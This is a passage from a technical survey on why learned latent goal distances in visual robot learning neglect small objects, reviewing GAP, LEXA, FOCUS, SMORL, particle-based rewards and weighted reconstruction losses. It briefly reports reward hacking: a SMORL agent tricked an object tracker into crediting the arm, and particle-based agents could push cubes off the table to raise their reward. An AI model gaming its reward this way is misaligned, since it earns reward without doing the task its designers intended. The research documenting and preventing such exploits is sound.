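It's less clear that the difference image caused the improvement. On recordings that end at the goal, SVG with GAP had a lower prediction error than ordinary SVG in both datasets, but a version that was given the goal and predicted ordinary frames did just as well. Both versions received the last frame of the video they were predicting, which ordinary SVG did not. That frame shows where the spoon ends up, which makes prediction easier whatever the decoder reconstructs. The experiment measured only prediction error,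 and no real robot planned with these models.

### The arm stays in the difference

GAP removes the parts of the image that already match the goal, but the arm often doesn't match. In the arm-and-puck scene, the difference image is +1 where an object should be and −1 where it is now. If the arm and puck are both out of place, the arm fills 1,200 pixels of the difference and the puck fills 40. The rest of this argument is an inference from that example, because Suraj Nair and colleagues did not compare goal images with the arm in different poses.

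With a decoder variance of 1, leaving the puck out of the code adds 20 nats to the loss. Encoding it takes about 11 nats, because the code must specify both its current position and its goal position. The puck is therefore worth encoding up to $\beta \approx 1.8$, and the arm up to about 54. These limits are the same as for a VAE that rebuilds the whole image, because switching to the difference doubles both the error from omitting the puck or the arm and the information needed to encode it. The arm therefore keeps its full advantage over the puck.

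Random training data could make the model slightly more likely to neglect the puck, because the arm moves at almost every step but may seldom touch it. If the puck moves in only one stretch out of ten, omitting it adds 2 nats on average. Encoding whether and where it moved takes about 1.4 nats on average, so the limit falls from 1.8 to about 1.4. The puck then accounts for only about 0.3% of the squared error in the difference images.

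An ordinary VAE would, however, use part of its code for a box that covers 200 pixels and stands somewhere different in each episode, because leaving it out would lose about 100 nats. In GAP's difference image, the box is blank if nobody moves it. GAP should therefore help most on a crowded table and least in a scene with only an arm and a puck. The tabletop experiments, with three blocks and distractor objects, were closer to the crowded case.

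A later paper with the same first author, *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), describes this weakness of goal images in general terms. A goal image for pushing a single object also fixes the positions of the robot and all the other objects. Nair and colleagues replaced goal images with instructions such as "move the stapler" and trained a classifier to predict whether the change from the first image to the current one fulfils the instruction. The classifier's output serves as the reward, which need not penalise the arm's pose. In simulation, the method did about 30% better than versions that used goal images.

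In *ResWAM*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to predict its next actions together with the change in the scene over those actions. They measured the change by subtracting the current frame's features from the future frame's, using a frozen image encoder instead of pixels. Their maps show the largest changes on the moving arm, the gripper and the object it handles, while the background is nearly blank. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% when it predicted the complete future features and 89.9% when it predicted only actions. The arm's share of the difference may help this policy, which has to output arm movements, but in GAP the same share enters the distance used to decide whether the puck has reached its place.

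Suraj Nair and colleagues expect GAP to work less well in scenes with changing light or moving distractor objects, because these changes stay in the difference and the model still has to represent them. They think solving this would probably require a person to indicate which kinds of change matter for the goal. The robot's arm is easier to deal with, because its joint angles are enough to locate its pixels, as Hu and colleagues showed with their split planning cost. GAP could also leave those pixels out of the difference, but Nair and colleagues kept them in for their experiments.

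## LEXA and methods that compare object codes

A robot arm can match its pose in a goal image in a few steps, but moving a puck across the table takes many more. A distance measured in the steps the robot still needs should therefore depend mainly on the puck, however few pixels it covers. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* with LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent that learns from camera images without rewards from its environment. They trained LEXA with a step-based distance and, for comparison, with an ordinary similarity between latent codes. Later methods returned to comparing codes but used only the object's.

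### One world model and two policies

LEXA builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. The world model has an encoder, a recurrent network that carries a latent state $s_t$ from one time step to the next, and a decoder that rebuilds each camera image. Like a VAE, it trains on a reconstruction term and a KL term. LEXA repeats four steps:

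1. The world model trains on the images recorded so far.
2. A policy called the explorer trains on imagined sequences. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and the explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions, which tends to be high in unfamiliar situations.
3. Another policy, the achiever, trains on imagined sequences to reach goal images from earlier recordings.
4. The explorer and the achiever take turns controlling the robot, and their recordings join the training data.

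After training, a person supplies a goal image and the achiever tries to reach it.

### Similarity of codes or number of steps

The simpler of LEXA's two rewards is the cosine similarity between the current latent state and the goal's latent state,

$$r_t = \frac{s_t \cdot s_g}{\|s_t\|\,\|s_g\|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Mendonca and colleagues explain that this reward suits scenes in which the robot directly controls most of the pixels, such as a walking robot that has to hold a pose. When a goal image shows an arm and objects, the reward favours matching everything, and the arm is by far the easiest part to match. They report that the resulting policies "ignore objects".

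Their explanation depends on both how easily the arm moves and how large it looks. The trade-off on the hurdle tasks in *ROLL* also depended on both.

The alternative is a temporal distance, a network $d$ that estimates how many steps separate two images. It trains as follows.

1. The world model generates a sequence of latent states under the achiever's current policy.
2. The algorithm picks two states $k$ steps apart and predicts the encoder's output, or embedding, for each.
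3. The network learns to output $k/H$ for this pair, where $H$ is the length of the imagined sequence.
4. One pair in ten comes from two different sequences, and for these the network learns to output the maximum distance. Without such pairs, it would never see goals that are too far away to reach within one sequence.

The reward is $-d(\hat e_t, e_g)$, where $\hat e_t$ is the predicted embedding of the current state and $e_g$ is the embedding of the goal image.

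Suppose the arm can reach any pose in 5 steps and pushing the puck into place takes 20. If both are out of place, the robot needs about 25 steps to push the puck and return to the photographed pose. If the arm copies the pose without moving the puck, the robot still needs about 25 steps, because it has to go back to the puck. Copying the pose therefore earns almost no reward, whereas it earned 82% of the pixel-distance reward in the arm-and-puck example.

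This works only if the imagined sequences contain moving objects. If the achiever never touches the puck, the puck appears in two different places only in pairs from different sequences, which all have the maximum distance. The network can then learn that a misplaced puck is far from the goal, but not that some misplaced pucks are closer than others.

### Results on robots with and without objects

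The researchers trained each version of LEXA on four simulated benchmarks and measured how often it had reached the goal at the end of an episode. The table gives average success rates from three training runs.

| Benchmark | Scene | Cosine similarity | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Robot only | 73.1% | 36.7% |
| Quadruped | Robot only | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| RoboBins | Arm, two blocks, two bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
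| RoboKitchen | Arm, kettle, light switch, cabinets and other objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |

The cosine reward did better than the temporal-distance reward in environments with only the robot, but worse in those with objects. On RoboBins, the cosine reward's average includes goals that only require the arm to reach a position. The two rewards differed most on the goals that involved both blocks.

The gap was much wider in the kitchen. The researchers think this is because the kitchen has many more objects, none as clearly visible as the blocks. They also say that the temporal distance helped LEXA attend to small parts such as the light switch. This fits the pixel-area explanation, but the kitchen differs from the bins in more than object size. Its tasks need different movements, and success required every object to be in the right place, including those the robot was supposed to leave alone.

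A step-counting distance was not enough by itself. Dynamic Distance Learning, an older method that also estimates the number of steps but has no separate explorer, succeeded on 35.4% of the RoboBins goals, fewer than LEXA with the cosine reward, and on none of the kitchen goals. When the researchers removed LEXA's explorer, the agent no longer discovered the more interesting tasks.

Methods that don't use cosine similarity can also neglect objects. The DIAYN baseline learns a set of skills and tries to recognise which skill would lead to the goal image. Mendonca and colleagues gave it LEXA's explorer and the same kind of embedding. It could reach positions, but in harder tasks such as pushing it matched only the arm to the goal image.

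The researchers also ran LEXA with the temporal distance on two tasks from Skew-Fit. In Visual Pusher, the mean final distance from the goal was 2.3 cm, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit and 7.7 cm for RIG. In Visual Pickup, it was 1.4 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for Skew-Fit and 3.7 cm for RIG. These figures don't isolate the effect of the temporal distance, because LEXA also explores differently and uses a world model, and they report no cosine result for these tasks.

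A temporal distance still depends on a code that the world model learned by reconstruction, so it can't reflect anything the code omits. LEXA's success with the light switch suggests that the latent state contained the switch but the cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

A world model may retain small objects more easily than a VAE that encodes single images. The world model's KL term compares the state inferred from the current image with the state predicted from the previous step, so information the model could already predict adds little to the penalty. In the arm-and-puck example, leaving out the puck adds 10 nats to the loss in each frame, or 500 nats over 50 frames. Encoding a stationary puck adds about 5.5 nats only once, if the recurrent network remembers it perfectly. Mendonca and colleagues did not measure how well LEXA's state tracks each object, so this estimate is untested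 for that agent.

*Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) keeps the temporal distance as the goal-reaching reward but changes how LEXA chooses the goals from which it explores.

### The 2024 re-test

*Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2024) retested both of LEXA's rewards on four simulated tasks with image goals. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target, and nothing else moves. In Cube Move, Shelf Place and Pick&Place, the arm has to move a cube.

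The cosine reward performed best of all methods on Reacher but failed on the three cube tasks. Ferraro and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent matching the arm, the visually dominant part of the scene.

The simulator made each goal image by moving the object directly to its target. If the arm stayed at its starting pose, a policy could match most of the goal image by doing nothing. The paper doesn't state where the arm was.

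The temporal distance generally underperformed, contrary to Mendonca and colleagues' results. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that it needs a larger dataset, because a number of steps is a less informative training signal than a latent distance. They did not vary the amount of data to test this.

A difference in training may matter as much. All agents learned from a fixed dataset of a million steps that an exploration method had already recorded. In the original LEXA, the achiever also practised in the environment, which helps to correct errors in the world model. Without that practice, such errors may do more harm to a distance learned from the achiever's imagined sequences.

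The re-test also used the researchers' own implementation of LEXA, and each image-goal score averages only 10 episodes. Since scores range from 0 to 1, a single episode can change the average by up to 0.1. The failure of the cosine reward agrees with the original LEXA results, so it is more credible than the poor result for the temporal distance.

### A code for each object

Ferraro and colleagues (2024) kept the cosine similarity but removed the robot's arm from the comparison. Their method uses a world model from *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023), which modelled each object separately so that a robot could explore its interactions with objects more easily.

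1. The world model turns the camera image, the robot's joint readings and the object's position into a latent state $s_t$ for the whole scene.
2. A small network, the object extractor, receives $s_t$ and a label for one object, and outputs that object's code $s^{\text{obj}}_t$.
3. During training, a decoder rebuilds the object's mask, its segmented image and its position from the object code.
4. Another network, the position encoder, learns to predict the object code from the object's coordinates alone. Its training maximises the cosine similarity between its prediction and the extractor's output.
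5. If a user gives the goal as coordinates, the position encoder turns them into a goal code $s^{\text{obj}}_g$. If the user supplies a goal image, the world model encodes the image and the extractor produces the goal code.
6. The policy receives $s_t$ and $s^{\text{obj}}_g$, and its reward is

$$r_t = \frac{s^{\text{obj}}_t \cdot s^{\text{obj}}_g}{\|s^{\text{obj}}_t\|\,\|s^{\text{obj}}_g\|}.$$

Ferraro and colleagues call this a latent-conditioned policy. As in *ROLL*, the policy's input includes the arm, but the reward is meant to depend only on the object. The object extractor has access to the arm's pose through $s_t$, and its decoder's task doesn't prevent it from copying some of that information into the object code. Step 4 may discourage this. The position encoder can't predict the arm's pose from the object's coordinates, so if the matching loss also trains the extractor, it favours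 object codes that leave out the arm's pose.

### What the scores mean

The researchers measured performance with a normalised score,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p_t - p_g\|}{\|p_g\|}\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the position of the object (or, in Reacher, the arm's tip) and $p_g$ is its target. The score is 1 at the target. Objects normally start near the origin of the coordinate system, so $\|p_g\|$ is roughly the distance an object has to travel. An object that never moves from the origin therefore scores $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$.

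The main experiment used coordinates instead of images as goals. The overall scores below are averages over the four tasks, with 100 targets per task and three training runs.

| Agent | How the policy learns the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | From the latent state | 0.32 |
| FOCUS | From the latent state | 0.29 |
| Dreamer with position goals | Coordinates, directly | 0.60 |
| FOCUS with position goals | Coordinates, directly | 0.67 |
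| FOCUS with object-code goals | Object code, directly | 0.70 |

Dreamer and FOCUS scored slightly below what leaving the object at the origin would score. A score of 0.70 corresponds to closing about 64% of the distance to a single target, since $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$.

Much of the improvement from 0.32 to 0.70 has little to do with object codes. Dreamer and FOCUS received the target only as a few numbers that their world model had to compress and reconstruct along with thousands of pixel values, and it reconstructed the target poorly. Passing the coordinates straight to the policy raised Dreamer's score to 0.60 without giving each object a separate code. The object-code version of FOCUS scored 0.03 higher than the coordinate version, a difference smaller than the standard errors of the overall scores (0.08 to 0.09).

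Image goals test object codes better than coordinate goals do, because a goal image includes an arm pose that the agent could copy. FOCUS with object-code goals beat both versions of LEXA on all three cube tasks and performed only about 10% worse than it did with coordinate goals. This small drop suggests that the object code mostly excluded the arm. But each result again comes from 10 episodes.

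The method needs an object mask in training and the object's position as an input. Ferraro and colleagues calculated each position by finding the mask's centre and converting it to workspace coordinates with the camera's calibration data. This measurement is coarser when the mask is small. They suggest this is why object codes did better than coordinates on Shelf Place, where the camera is further away (0.70 against 0.59 for FOCUS).

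The world model receives the position directly, so these results don't show that reconstructing pixels would have preserved a small object's position. In the same paper, Dreamer had trouble representing a target marker less than five pixels wide, even though the marker stayed still during each episode. The 50-frame estimate above is therefore probably too optimistic.

### SMORL: discovering objects without labels

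Some methods find objects without masks or position measurements. SMORL (self-supervised multi-object reinforcement learning), introduced in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020), uses SCALOR, a model that learns to represent a video as a background plus a set of objects. For each object, SCALOR outputs one code for appearance, $z^{\text{what}}$, and another for position and size, $z^{\text{where}}$. It learns without object labels by reconstructing the video frames, again with a KL term.

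During training, the robot picks one detected object and imagines a new location for it. The appearance code of the object stays the same, and the algorithm draws a new $z^{\text{where}}$ from a distribution fitted to earlier detections. To compute the reward, it finds the detected object $\hat k$ whose appearance is closest to the goal's:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\|z^{\text{where}}_{\hat k} - z^{\text{where}}_g\| & \text{if } \|z^{\text{what}}_{\hat k} - z^{\text{what}}_g\| < \alpha,\\[2pt] r_{\text{no goal}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

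The constant $r_{\text{no goal}}$ is a penalty for losing sight of the object. Appearance only determines which objects to compare, so the arm's pose and the object's pixel area don't directly influence the distance. Moving a small puck by 10 pixels changes its position code by as much as moving a large box by 10 pixels.

When a person supplies a goal image, SCALOR splits it into objects, and the policy works on them one at a time. The arm can be one of these objects. Unlike a distance between whole scenes, this method gives no reward for the arm's pose while the robot is working on a puck.

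An earlier version of the reward found the object using the identity that SCALOR assigns to each object and tracks from frame to frame. The tracker assumes that two objects can't occupy the same place in the image, so the agent learned to hold the arm directly above the object until the tracker transferred the object's identity to the arm. The agent then moved the arm to the goal position and collected the reward, leaving the object behind. Matching objects by appearance prevented this.

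Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit on a simulated Sawyer arm with one or two pucks, with five training runs each. SMORL performed about as well as the best of the other methods when the pucks always started in the same places in front of the arm, and clearly better when the starting places were random. With two randomly placed pucks, RIG showed no progress after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving.

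Part of this advantage comes from working on one puck at a time. The researchers also trained agents on exact positions instead of images. With three or four pucks, a standard algorithm that received all the coordinates at once failed to rearrange any of them, whereas SMORL still could. These agents had no image encoder, so neglect by an encoder can't explain the difference.

With images, SMORL still performed significantly worse than a standard algorithm with access to true positions. The researchers suspect that hidden objects, missed detections and imperfect matching caused the gap.

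They also measured how cleanly the codes separate the objects' coordinates. A VAE of the whole scene did poorly, possibly because the coordinates all had the same variance. In the linear model from earlier sections, a VAE can mix components of equal variance without increasing its loss, so one latent dimension can depend on the positions of two pucks.

### Latent particles and matched distances

*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) replaced SCALOR with deep latent particles, a VAE whose code is a set of small vectors. Each of the 24 particles has a position in the image, a width and height, a depth, a transparency and four numbers for appearance. The model was trained on 600,000 images of a simulated arm and coloured cubes, taken by two cameras while a random policy controlled the arm.

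The current image and the goal image each produce an unordered set of particles, so the reward first has to match them. Let $x$ be a current particle and $y$ a goal particle, with positions $p_x$ and $p_y$. Each current particle picks the goal particle with the most similar appearance, and $X_j$ is the group that picked goal particle $y_j$. In the same way, $Y_i$ is the group of goal particles that picked current particle $x_i$. Leaving out empty groups, the distance is approximately

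$$D = \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X_j}\|p_x - p_{y_j}\|_1 \;+\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y_i}\|p_y - p_{x_i}\|_1 .$$

Averaging within each group keeps the result from being dominated by many particles that match the same partner. The reward is the negative of this distance, averaged over the two cameras.

The arm also has particles, and the formula doesn't exclude them. The researchers labelled the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes, and trained a small classifier to separate cubes from everything else. The reward uses only the particles classified as cubes. They also added a penalty for particles without a good match, because an agent could otherwise increase its reward by pushing cubes off the table or hiding them.

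The policy that Haramati and colleagues trained takes all the objects as input at once, so it can learn tasks in which one cube obstructs another. SMORL instead assumes that the robot can move each object independently. To compare the methods, they rebuilt SMORL with the same particles and two cameras. They counted an attempt as successful only if every cube ended within a threshold distance of its goal, set slightly smaller than a cube's effective radius.

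| Method and training reward | Two cubes | Three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Particle policy, true positions | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| Particle policy, matched particles | 76.5% | 58.0% |
| SMORL, matched particles | 83.8% | 50.9% |

The particle policy had the same kind of image input under both rewards, so its drops of 20 and 34 percentage points measure the effect of replacing true positions with matched particles in the reward. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drops to noise in the particle positions and to hidden cubes. With more cubes, the arm or another cube is more likely to hide at least one.

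They also trained a policy on a VAE's single code for the whole scene. Its reward came from the cubes' true positions, so neglect of small objects could affect only its input. The policy learned to move one cube but made no progress with two or more. This failure doesn't show that the VAE's code left out the cubes, since a policy with a similar simple network also did much worse than the object-based methods, even with exact coordinates as input.

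Slot Attention, another way to split an image into objects, represented each image with 10 codes, called slots. It worked as well as particles for one cube, but with two cubes it often put both into a single slot. The policy then pushed both cubes to the midpoint between their goals and had a success rate of about 0%. The researchers kept their own model from merging objects by using many particles that could each store very little about appearance.

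Matching by appearance can fail when colours are unfamiliar. The particle model represented colours absent from its training data as the closest familiar colour, such as brown as green, so two cubes could become indistinguishable. The success rate on three cubes was 92% with the training colours, but 38% with colours new only to the policy and 55% with colours new to both the policy and the particle model.

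The cubes were all the same size, so these experiments don't test whether large objects still dominate the distance. Large objects might dominate it by having more particles. When the researchers stretched the cubes into longer blocks, the model represented each block as several cubes. In a scene with one long block and one small cube, several of the groups in the distance could belong to the block and only one to the cube.

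### Whether object discovery misses small objects

A distance between matched objects can only include objects that the model has found. SCALOR and the particle model both learn by reconstruction, so they could leave out a small object for the same reason an ordinary VAE does. In the arm-and-puck example, a scene VAE keeps the puck up to $\beta \approx 1.8$ and only has to store its position. A separate object code also has to describe the object's appearance and size. If that took another 4 nats, the limit would fall to about 1.05.

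A discovery model such as SCALOR either gives the puck an object code or doesn't, whereas in a scene VAE the puck can lose influence gradually as the KL term shrinks the dimensions that encode it. If SCALOR misses the puck in the goal image, the puck never becomes a sub-goal and the robot won't try to move it. If SCALOR misses it in the current image, the reward is the same constant penalty wherever the puck is, unless another object looks similar enough to take its place.

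Research on object discovery supports this concern. In *Learning Object-Centric Representation via Reverse Hierarchy Guidance*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) observed that slot-based models often miss small, inconspicuous objects. They attribute this partly to the reconstruction objective, because omitting an object that covers few pixels increases the loss only slightly. The models' features for small objects were also blurred and easy to confuse with the background.

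During training, their remedy uses the slots' masks as labels for a segmentation task, which pulls each object's features towards its slot. When the trained model processes a new image, it searches for groups of features that are far from every slot and turns each group into an additional slot.

The researchers report that the improvement was largest for small objects. On CLEVRTex, a set of rendered scenes with textured objects, the average overlap between found and true objects was 80.3%, compared with 46.7% for an earlier model with the same slot module. Searching for missed objects raised the overlap only to 80.5%, so the change in training accounted for nearly all of the gain, though the two models also differed in their reconstruction losses and other details.

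Another option is to change what the decoder reconstructs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found that a model trained to reconstruct pixels discovers objects only in datasets where colour mostly distinguishes them. Its own model reconstructs the features of a pretrained image network, which let it group objects in real photographs. SMORL's pucks and Haramati and colleagues' cubes had distinct colours, so the success of those methods may not carry over to cluttered kitchens.

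Very small objects remain difficult. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) separates foreground from background before it looks for individual objects, and reports that extremely small ones can be lost to the background at that stage. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) reports that its model for discovering objects in video occasionally fails to give extremely small objects their own slots. Both papers illustrate the problem with selected failure cases, which don't show how often it occurs or how small an object has to be before it is missed.

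## Object size and weighting in the reconstruction loss

Most of the evidence so far compares whole methods, which differ in much more than how they treat small objects. Ferraro and colleagues also ran a narrower experiment to find out why Dreamer agents were so poor at moving objects to a target. They changed the size of one element in the camera image and kept the rest of the scene the same. They then tried the most obvious remedy, giving the neglected part of the loss more weight.

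### Shrinking the target

The experiment used Reacher, in which the arm's tip has to reach a target that appears in a new place in every episode and stays there. In one version, the camera image shows a marker at the target. In the other, the image doesn't show the target, and the agent receives its coordinates separately. In both versions, Dreamer's world model has to store the target's position in its latent state, because that state is the policy's only input.

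The researchers first compared the two versions on Reacher and Cube Move, using both Dreamer and FOCUS, their world model with a code for each object. A trial succeeded if the arm's tip or the cube ended within 5 cm of the target. Both agents did far better with a drawn marker. Success rates were also higher where the world model reconstructed the target's position more accurately.

Ferraro and colleagues explain this by counting the values the decoder has to reconstruct. Coordinates add at most three, while a marker adds three colour values for every pixel it covers. The loss sums the errors in all these values, so a larger marker has more influence on what the latent state contains.

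To test the effect of object size, researchers trained Dreamer on Reacher with target markers of several sizes. As the marker shrank, the latent state represented the target less well, and the policy reached it less reliably. Below about five pixels in diameter, larger features of the scene dominated the latent state. A single-pixel marker adds three numbers, as many as the coordinates do, and the agent did as badly with it as with coordinates alone. Its value estimates were also poor, which the researchers take as a sign that it lacked information about the target.

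The arm-and-puck example gives a similar limit. Its puck covers about 20 pixels, the same as a white disc five pixels wide. With a decoder variance of 1, omitting a white disc of diameter $d$ pixels adds about $\pi d^2/8$ nats to the loss, or 9.8 nats at five pixels, 3.5 at three and 0.4 at one. Encoding the disc's position takes about 5.5 nats, so at $\beta = 1$ a VAE would drop any disc narrower than about 3.7 pixels. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Dreamer's world model has a memory and could in principle store a stationary marker once per episode.

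The researchers shrank a target marker, not an object that the robot had to move. Both agents accurately reconstructed the position of whichever thing was being moved, the arm's tip or the cube. This doesn't show that small movable objects would be reconstructed accurately, because the researchers did not shrink the cube, and the world model received the cube's position as numbers in addition to the image. The reward was the distance between the positions of the object and the target, not between two latent codes. The experiment therefore shows that a pixel loss can leave a small feature out of the policy's input, but it doesn't directly test latent distance.

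### Raising the target's coefficient

If the target disappears from the reconstruction because it contributes too little to the loss, giving it more weight should bring it back. Ferraro and colleagues tested this by training Dreamer world models on Reacher and Cube Move with different coefficients on the target's part of the loss. With very high coefficients, the models reconstructed the target better, and the agent could then learn the task.

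They say only that they rescaled the target's part of the loss, which may mean the loss on its coordinates rather than its pixels. If so, the result shows that the latent state had enough capacity to represent the target, but not that an encoder could pick a tiny marker out of the image if the loss rewarded it enough.

The researchers gave the policy the target directly instead of adopting this remedy. They expect the best coefficient to depend on how many pixels are relevant, whether the task is in two or three dimensions, and what else the agent observes, so each new task may require a new search.

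They also contrast their finding with *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an extensive study of how a world model's reward loss and image loss interact. A reward is one number per step, while a 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288, so the image loss can easily outweigh the reward loss, just as the arm can outweigh the puck. Balancing the two losses doesn't help a small object, however, because the puck and the arm are both part of the image loss.

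### A weight for each pixel

A weighted reconstruction loss addresses that imbalance directly. It multiplies the squared error of each pixel $k$ by a weight $w_k$:

$$\sum_k w_k\,(x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2 .$$

With a Gaussian decoder, giving a pixel a weight of 30 has the same effect as dividing its assumed noise variance by 30. In an ordinary VAE, a missing puck can be explained as noise, but the weight makes the assumed noise in the puck's pixels so small that a missing puck becomes very improbable.

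In the arm-and-puck example, the arm covers 600 pixels and the puck 20, so a weight of 30 on the puck's pixels makes the two count equally. Suppose the weight applies to whichever pixels the puck covers in each training image. If the code contains nothing about the puck's position, the decoder's best guess is a haze of 13% brightness over the whole table. The loss is then about 260 nats higher than with a perfect reconstruction, compared with 10 nats higher without the weight. Encoding the position takes 5.5 nats, so the VAE encodes the puck up to $\beta \approx 47$, close to the arm's limit of 54.

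The weight also makes the puck's rough position worth storing. Storing which sixteenth of the frame contains the puck takes 2.8 nats of information, and this improves the reconstruction term by about 177 nats with the weight, compared with less than 1 nat without it.

Exact placement benefits much less from weighting. Suppose the code has narrowed the puck's position to a region of 40 pixels, twice the puck's area. The remaining uncertainty adds 5 nats to the loss without a weight and 9.7 with a weight of 30, and no weight can raise this above 10. The weight applies only to the pixels the puck covers, so the decoder can draw a bright blob over all 40 pixels, and the 20 wrong ones add only their unweighted error. Extending the weight to a margin around the puck would penalise such blobs more heavily.

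We can use the earlier linear VAE to calculate how much the weight changes the latent distance. In that model, the arm has six components with variance 30 and the puck has two with variance 1. If the arm and the puck occupy separate pixels, a weight $w$ on the puck's pixels multiplies the variance of the puck's components by $w$. The table shows the puck's share of the average squared latent distance for two values of the activation threshold $\beta v$.

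| Weight on the puck | Puck's share, threshold 0.8 | Puck's share, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 0% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 10.6% |
| 30 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 300 | 25.5% | 26.2% |

If the code has stopped representing the puck, giving the puck a weight of 30 in the reconstruction loss makes the code represent it again, and the puck then accounts for a quarter of the goal distance. Raising the weight to 300 barely increases that share, because the arm still has six active dimensions in the code and the puck has only two. By the calculation for the hurdle tasks, a 25% share makes pushing the puck worthwhile only if the robot can finish within 12 of the 50 steps. Weighting can therefore get a neglected object into the code, but the arm's pose can still dominate the reward.

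Very high weights also cause problems. At a weight of 300, a highlight on the puck with a variance of 0.01 counts as if its variance were 3. This is above both thresholds in the table, so the highlight gets its own latent dimension and contributes to the distance. At a threshold of 0.8, that dimension's variance would be 0.73, more than three times that of the puck's unweighted position. The reward would then depend partly on how light falls on the puck.

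If the weights must average 1 over the image, raising the puck's weight lowers the weight of every other pixel. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the remaining pixels have a weight of 0.17, and the arm's components fall from 30 to 5.1. At 10,000 to 1, they fall to 0.6, below both thresholds, and the code no longer represents the arm. This would improve the reward, but the policy would then need joint readings or, as in ROLL, a second encoder to locate the arm.

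### Weights from image gradients

Weighting the reconstruction loss requires a way to choose the weights. *PatchVAE*, by Gupta and colleagues, computes them from the image alone, without labels or a training signal. It applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness, and averages the magnitude of its output over patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each patch's weight is proportional to this average, and the weights add up to 1. Busy regions therefore count for more than plain ones.

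In the arm-and-puck image, a patch containing the whole puck would hold about 16 pixels of outline, and a patch on a straight edge of the arm would hold eight. This procedure would therefore give the puck's patch roughly twice the weight of the edge patch, and patches inside the arm almost none. That would reduce the arm's advantage, but removing it would take a factor of 30. A grey puck with half the contrast would lose this extra weight, because its outline would produce half the response.

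Weighting the loss by image gradients could favor the background over small objects when the background is textured. The brick walls that Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE reproduced in unhelpful detail are full of edges, so gradient weights would have given them more weight. A plain puck on a wooden table could get a lower weight than the grain of the wood.

Gupta and colleagues tested the weighted loss on image classification. They trained each model without labels, kept part of its encoder and trained a classifier on top. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the weights raised an ordinary VAE's accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%. On CIFAR100, a set of small images, the weights lowered accuracy from 28.6% to 28.3% in the test that kept the largest part of the encoder fixed. A classifier has to recognise what is in a picture, while a goal distance has to reflect where things are, so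 these results are weak evidence of whether the code would track a puck.

### Weights from segmentation masks

A person who knows the task can mark the relevant pixels. Kim, Lanier and Fox (2025) added this to Dreamer in *Make the Pertinent Salient* and called the result Segmentation Dreamer. The encoder still receives the full camera image, but the decoder must reconstruct a version in which everything outside a mask is black. Unlike ROLL, the method needs masks only during training.

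The masks come from the simulator or from a pretrained segmentation network that the researchers fine-tuned on one, five or ten labelled examples. Such a network sometimes misses part of a relevant object, and the target image then shows black where the object should be. Training on that target would teach the model to leave the object out. To prevent this, a second decoder learns to predict the mask from the latent state, and the image loss skips any pixel that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmentation network does not:

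$$\sum_k (1-n_k)\,(m_k x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 inside the segmentation network's mask and 0 outside, and $n_k$ is 1 for the pixels to skip.

In the Reacher task, this selective loss raised the average return from 415 to 597 with masks from a network given a single example. Kim and colleagues still count Reacher as a failure for that network, because one example was too few for it to segment the task's small objects well. The selective loss probably helps most when the mask errors are brief. If the network misses a tiny object in nearly every frame, the second decoder learns to miss it too, and the loss skips no pixels.

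The best evidence on manipulation comes from six tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens doors and drawers and presses buttons and handles. The researchers used ten labelled examples because preliminary tests had shown that a network called SegFormer handled small objects well with that number. Segmentation Dreamer did better than the other methods overall, and its advantage was larger on tasks with small objects, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the other methods' tendency to underestimate small objects that matter greatly for the task.

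The experiment is also consistent with a simpler explanation. In every run, videos of driving cars played behind the robot, and the masks removed them from the reconstruction target, so the gain may come mostly from ignoring the videos. The videos could have been especially distracting when the relevant object was small. RePo, the strongest competing method, does not reconstruct images, so a pixel loss can't explain its weakness on small objects.

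The masks also cover both the arm and the objects, with the same weight for each. The method therefore changes nothing in the arm-and-puck example, where the background is already black and the arm covers 30 times as many pixels as the puck. Masks of this kind stop the background, but not the robot, from outweighing a small object. Since the masks distinguish between objects before the method merges them, a user could give the puck a higher weight, but the researchers did not try this.

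A mask can also leave out something that matters. On Cheetah Run, in which a simulated two-legged animal learns to run, the first mask included only the animal's body, and the agent did worse than a Dreamer agent trained without background videos. Adding the ground to the mask made learning faster and brought performance closer to that Dreamer agent's, presumably because running depends on contact with the ground. A similar mistake would be easy to make on ROLL's hurdle tasks, where a mask of only the arm and the puck would remove the hurdles from the reconstruction target.

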